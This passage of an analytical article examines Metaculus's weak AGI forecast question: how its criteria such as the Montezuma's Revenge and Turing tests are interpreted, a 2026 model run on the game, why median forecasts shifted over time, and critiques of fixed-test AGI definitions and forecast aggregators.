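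Colbourn then quoted the requirement's closing words, "a single system applicable to many problems". Fergusq replied that modern language models are single systems by nature and that fine-tuning on one task probably makes them worse at unrelated ones. Colbourn conceded the point and added that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it already looked possible.

Fergusq was right that the text permits training on the four tasks. The concession went a little too far, though, because the words Colbourn quoted still impose a requirement. A network that could do only these four tasks would be a single system but not "applicable to many problems". The Turing test also requires some breadth, since a judge with 25 minutes can ask about anything, and fergusq accepted that it was not a narrow task. A fine-tuned GPT-5 would probably satisfy both conditions, but its breadth would come from its original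 training, and its success at Montezuma's Revenge would be little evidence of whether it could learn another game.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) studied this in game-playing agents, including on Montezuma's Revenge, and found that training them to keep imitating their earlier behaviour helped. A developer who followed fergusq's approach would therefore have to repeat the conversation and exam tests after teaching the model the game.

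Fergusq also concluded that if some forecasters read the requirement as Colbourn did and others read it literally, they were predicting different events, and their combined median is hard to use as evidence for anything. How much this matters depends on whether anyone builds the narrow system, because both readings give the same date if the first model to pass is an ordinary commercial one.

### Krug's run in September 2026

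In September 2026, a user named Joey Krug had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary commercial model, play the real game through level 3. Models from the previous spring had been well below the level of specialist agents at Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026), which tested systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that agents trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

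GPT-6 Astra was much better at unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with members of the public on puzzles whose rules players have to discover. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. Such a harness is not specific to any game, so it would not obviously violate the single-system requirement.

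It is still unclear how many rooms the model entered in Krug's run. The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, and a player can finish a level without entering all of them, as the Go-Explore paper notes. The model went through the pyramid three times, which makes it more likely that it saw every part, but a panel would need a room-by-room count and would have to decide whether entering a room on level 2 counts as entering the same room on level 1. A few missing rooms would matter little, because the criterion concerns what a system is able to do, and a model that can survive three levels could probably visit the remaining rooms if told to.

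Language models usually play with the game paused while they choose a move, so it also matters how time is counted. At four seconds a decision, 5.4 million decisions would take 250 days. The criterion refers to the "equivalent" of real-time play, which suggests counting time inside the game. Researchers already did this for programs that ran the emulator faster than normal, and it would be odd to treat slow programs differently. On that reading, pauses would not count, and a run through three levels would use only a small part of the allowance. The argument against this reading is that pausing removes the need for quick reactions, which is much of what makes the game hard for people.

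The remaining doubt is whether the model learned the game at all, since GPT-6 Astra had almost certainly read about Montezuma's Revenge in training and may have known the map. In January fergusq had raised a similar objection, that a developer could train a model on very similar games and then give it less than 100 hours of the real one. The wording favours the model here. The original SAT criterion limited how many exams the training data could contain, so the author had thought about prior exposure, yet the game criterion limits only play, which doesn't include reading a walkthrough. Recordings of other people's games are a harder case, because a model trained on thousands of hours of them would have had much of the benefit of practice.

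Metaculus had not resolved the question by 26 October 2026. Even a panel that accepted the run on all three points would have needed evidence that GPT-6 Astra itself could pass the conversation test.

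## Whether the forecast still measured progress in AI

Language models improved quickly between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but for most of that year Metaculus users moved their predicted date for weak AGI later. The table shows the median community prediction at seven points and roughly how far away that date was each time.

| Month of forecast | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
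| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | 24 months |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 25 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 13 months |

The last figure almost certainly dates from July, although a copy of the Metaculus list dated 26 October 2026 also includes it. A copy from 26 July has exactly the same text, including the count of 682 comments, and a question with about 1,800 forecasters is unlikely to have gone three months without any change. The lower quartile, 23 September 2026, was therefore still two months away when forecasters set it, whereas the October date would put it in the past. The forecast also came before Krug's run on Montezuma's Revenge. Both copies list the question as open, but if the October copy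 was out of date, it confirms only that the question was open in July.

The median date on Metaculus's weak AGI question was more than nine months earlier in the July copy than in the June one. The median on the stronger AGI question moved even more, from February 2033 to November 2030, so forecasters had probably come to expect faster progress in general. Users posted 65 comments on the weak AGI question between the two copies, more than in the previous seven months.

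Over a longer period, the forecast date moved much earlier and then partly back. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, put the wait at a little over two years that March and wondered whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI that some people had said would never come. Three years later, the forecast date was still about two years away.

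The researcher Stefan Schubert remarked on this pattern in 2026, and Ethan Mollick shared the remark in March. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), forecasters by then expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The article gives the earlier forecast as 2026 but is unclear about when Metaculus users changed their minds. The comparison with 2023 is more reliable. The March 2026 median was more than two years later than the one The Decoder had reported, even though models had improved at almost everything in between.

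### Why the date receded

A forecast of when something will happen moves later as time passes without it happening. If someone agreed with the community forecast in July 2025 and had seen no qualifying system by 28 December, its lower quartile, they would have to drop the 25% they had put on earlier dates and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. Their new median would be the 62.5% point of the old forecast, which lies between its median of 2 May 2027 and its upper quartile of 9 May 2030. If they had spread their probability evenly between those two dates, the new median would be early November 2028. The community gave more weight to the nearer years, so the new median would be somewhat earlier than that, but it would still be roughly a year later than the old one without any bad news about AI.

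The median in February 2026 was earlier than this calculation suggests. Forecasters may have seen some good news, or many of them may have left old forecasts in place. They also had reason to keep some probability on past dates, since the panel can accept a system long after its announcement. In the 11 months from July 2025 to June 2026, the median moved almost 14 months later, so the passage of time alone could explain most of the change.

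Some forecasters may also have doubted that anyone would run the tests. This is an inference, because Metaculus publishes the combined forecast without people's reasons. In October 2025, the closest thing to an explanation on the page for Anthony's question was a list of "key factors" that users had proposed and voted on. A Chinese war over Taiwan had the most votes, 27, and was oddly marked as making weak AGI arrive earlier. A joke about an AI studying art in Vienna was second, with 22. Other factors included export controls and agents that could reliably carry out more than 50 steps. None concerned the four tests or who would run them.

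There is better evidence that people were not running the tests. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* compared OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. Astra had results on advanced mathematics, software engineering and unfamiliar puzzles. For Turing's imitation game, the test that most people associate with machine intelligence, the report had only evidence from earlier GPT models.

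Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 for the stronger AGI question in March 2026, nine months earlier than in October 2025. Over the same months, the weak AGI median moved six months later. If forecasters had simply come to expect slower AI progress, both dates should have moved later. A delay in testing or the passage of time would explain the difference, since either matters much more to a date two years away than to one seven years away.

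Other forecasters were moving in the opposite direction by then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked published forecasts by well-known researchers. During 2025, several of them, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later, and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, however, everyone who updated moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave detailed reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than the team had thought.

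Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on political questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The 2023 forecast for weak AGI seems to have been too early, because January 2026 passed without the question resolving. But forecasters of mathematics, coding and revenue were later surprised by how fast AI advanced, so disappointing progress in AI as a whole cannot explain why the forecast date for weak AGI kept moving later.

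### Short tests and long work

In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called both of Metaculus's AGI questions bad because all the tasks were short. A system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers, whose projects last for days or weeks. Someone could therefore expect, without contradiction, that AI would pass the tests within a few years but take decades to automate office work.

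The same complaint came up in 2025, when the careers charity 80,000 Hours cited the stronger AGI question as evidence that AGI might arrive by 2030. A critic objected that the question did not measure coherence over long periods or the ability to learn new tasks at human speed. The critic accepted that a system that passed might be AGI, or within a year or two of it, but considered that a large assumption. 80,000 Hours conceded that the question was "a mediocre proxy". It said it had used the forecast mainly to show how much opinion had shifted, and that it knew of no closer match to AGI on a public forecasting site.

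That spring, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, criticized the stronger AGI question in more detail. He thought it was too strict in requiring robotic skill, since a system could do remote office work or help with science without it, and too lenient in not testing long projects or new scientific ideas. He also suspected that Metaculus attracted people unusually interested in AI. In a 2022 survey that used the same definition, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, whereas Metaculus users in December 2024 gave the same chance by 2027. Much of that gap could come from the two years between the forecasts, which included the release of ChatGPT.

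Only some of these criticisms apply to the weak AGI question. It requires no robot, so the complaint about robotics does not apply, although learning an Atari game is also a skill that few employers need. The complaint about long projects applies more strongly, because the question's conversation test is much shorter. Todd's point about who uses Metaculus applies equally to both questions. The objection about learning speed is weaker, because the limit of 100 hours on Montezuma's Revenge was meant to measure learning speed, though only for one game.

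The weak AGI question leaves out the kind of evidence that changed Kokotajlo's mind in early 2026. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete, 80% of the time, software projects that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. A model could go from completing hour-long projects to year-long ones without getting any closer to passing the question's four tests.

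### Systems ahead of the question

A question can also resolve long after AI gains the ability it is supposed to mark. The participant in the 2024 discussion thought that very powerful systems, perhaps including some that deserved to be called AGI, could exist while both questions stayed open. One reason was that a judge could recognize even a brilliant chatbot by its trained refusals.

Leong had noted a milder version of the problem in 2023, which was that the forecast dates were for when the public would know about a system, not for when it would exist. Companies test models privately before release, so some gap is inevitable, and by September 2026 it could be large. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

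The question requires an AI system to pass four tests, so the last test passed sets the date. A model that passed three of them in 2023 and the fourth in 2027 would produce the same date as one that passed all four for the first time in 2027. Once the mathematics and the Winograd schemas were within easy reach, further progress on them could no longer affect the forecast. It then depended on judgements about one game, one conversation and whether people would arrange them. That makes it a poor guide for someone who wants to know when AI will change their job.

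### What forecasters had in mind

Many forecasters may also have been predicting their own idea of AGI rather than the four tests, as the participant in the 2024 discussion suspected. Another participant replied that users of a leading forecasting site ought to read the criteria, and that going by how much they "feel the AGI" was a sign of "epistemic rot". But this person also thought the forecasts were far too early for the criteria as written, which tends to support the first participant's suspicion.

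Metaculus's forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, gives some further support. The site asks how many months will separate the first "(weak) AGI" from the first superintelligence, and in July 2026 the median was 28.1. Adding this to the weak AGI median gives early January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger AGI question. In October 2025 the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the stronger question's median. If the medians are taken literally, forecasters expected superintelligence before a system that could hold a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car.

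Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had forecast the superintelligence gap, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. Robotics could also lag behind the rest of AI. Still, the simplest explanation is that people forecasting the gap pictured "weak AGI" as much closer to superintelligence than a program that passes a school exam and explores the pyramid in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

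### Expert agreement instead of written tests

VictorLi based a Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 on the Metaculus question, whose median was then 18 October 2025, but replaced its criteria. He promised to resolve the market to "yes" if he believed that a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. The market's probability was 29% in March 2025 and had dropped to 6% by October, according to the related markets listed beside Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*.

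One trader asked whether the market could resolve to "yes" if nobody had attempted the Turing test but experts thought a system would pass. VictorLi indicated that it could if most of them agreed, so nobody would need to stage a Loebner contest. Another trader asked what would happen if experts declared weak AGI while Montezuma's Revenge remained clearly unsolved, and got no clear answer.

The new obstacle was getting the experts to call a system weak AGI. VictorLi expected AI to reach weak AGI in time but bet on "no" because he doubted that they would. Metaculus users were similarly doubtful in October 2025, giving a 1% chance that a major lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. A price of 6% could therefore mean that traders thought the systems were not good enough, or that they thought the experts would not call them weak AGI in the ten weeks left.

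Users of the two sites also gave quite different odds for similar events. In August 2025, Anthony's question had a lower quartile of 9 January 2026, so Metaculus users gave roughly a one-in-four chance of an announcement by the end of the year. Two months later, Manifold traders gave 6%. Some of the difference comes from the two months that had passed and some from old forecasts on Metaculus. The rules alone would also have produced a gap, because Metaculus could decide years later that the date was in 2025, while VictorLi had promised a decision on 1 January 2026.

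### The case for fixed criteria

After Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, one forum reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. Someone replied that people were forecasting when AI would pass those particular tests, whatever the tests are called. This is the best defence of the question, because the tests stay the same when opinions about intelligence change. That prevents developers from claiming success early and sceptics from demanding something harder after each success.

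Looser definitions had practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* described a contract that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025. Some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and an expert panel must verify any claim that it has, so the panel has to decide what human-level intelligence is. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The weak AGI question specifies all three, although they look dated.

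Fixed tests also make forecasts from different years roughly comparable, though dropping the limit on SAT exams in the training data made them less so. They also show how uneven AI's abilities are. GPT-4 passed the SAT threshold in March 2023, but no ordinary commercial model got through three levels of Montezuma's Revenge until September 2026. That delay showed that a machine that is good at exams isn't necessarily good at games. Four separate forecasts would have shown this unevenness more clearly than one combined date.

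### Timeline dashboards

Many readers see these forecasts in lists and charts that leave out the criteria. Metaculus's own list in July 2026 began with the weak AGI question, followed by the stronger one and then others, including eleven about the world "five years after AGI". Forecasters on one of those eleven expected 39.7% of Americans to be in work by then, compared with about 60% in 2025. A reader could easily count the five years from the weak AGI date, although an AI passing that question's four easy tests would be very unlikely to put a third of workers out of a job.

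FutureSearch plotted a Metaculus forecast alongside those of 14 people and groups in a chart of when AI will automate most purely cognitive work. It acknowledged that this definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Neither of Metaculus's two questions fits the definition, because the weakly general AI question requires playing an Atari game and the other requires a robot.

Goodheart Labs merged forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and the prediction market Kalshi into a single estimate. In May 2026 the estimate had a median of 2031, with an 80% chance of a date between 2027 and 2043. Combining sources reduces the influence of any one badly worded question, but the result has no resolution criteria of its own, so nobody can score it. Any average that includes the weak AGI question is also earlier than one that uses only the stronger question. The medians of the two questions were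 more than four and a half years apart in June 2026.
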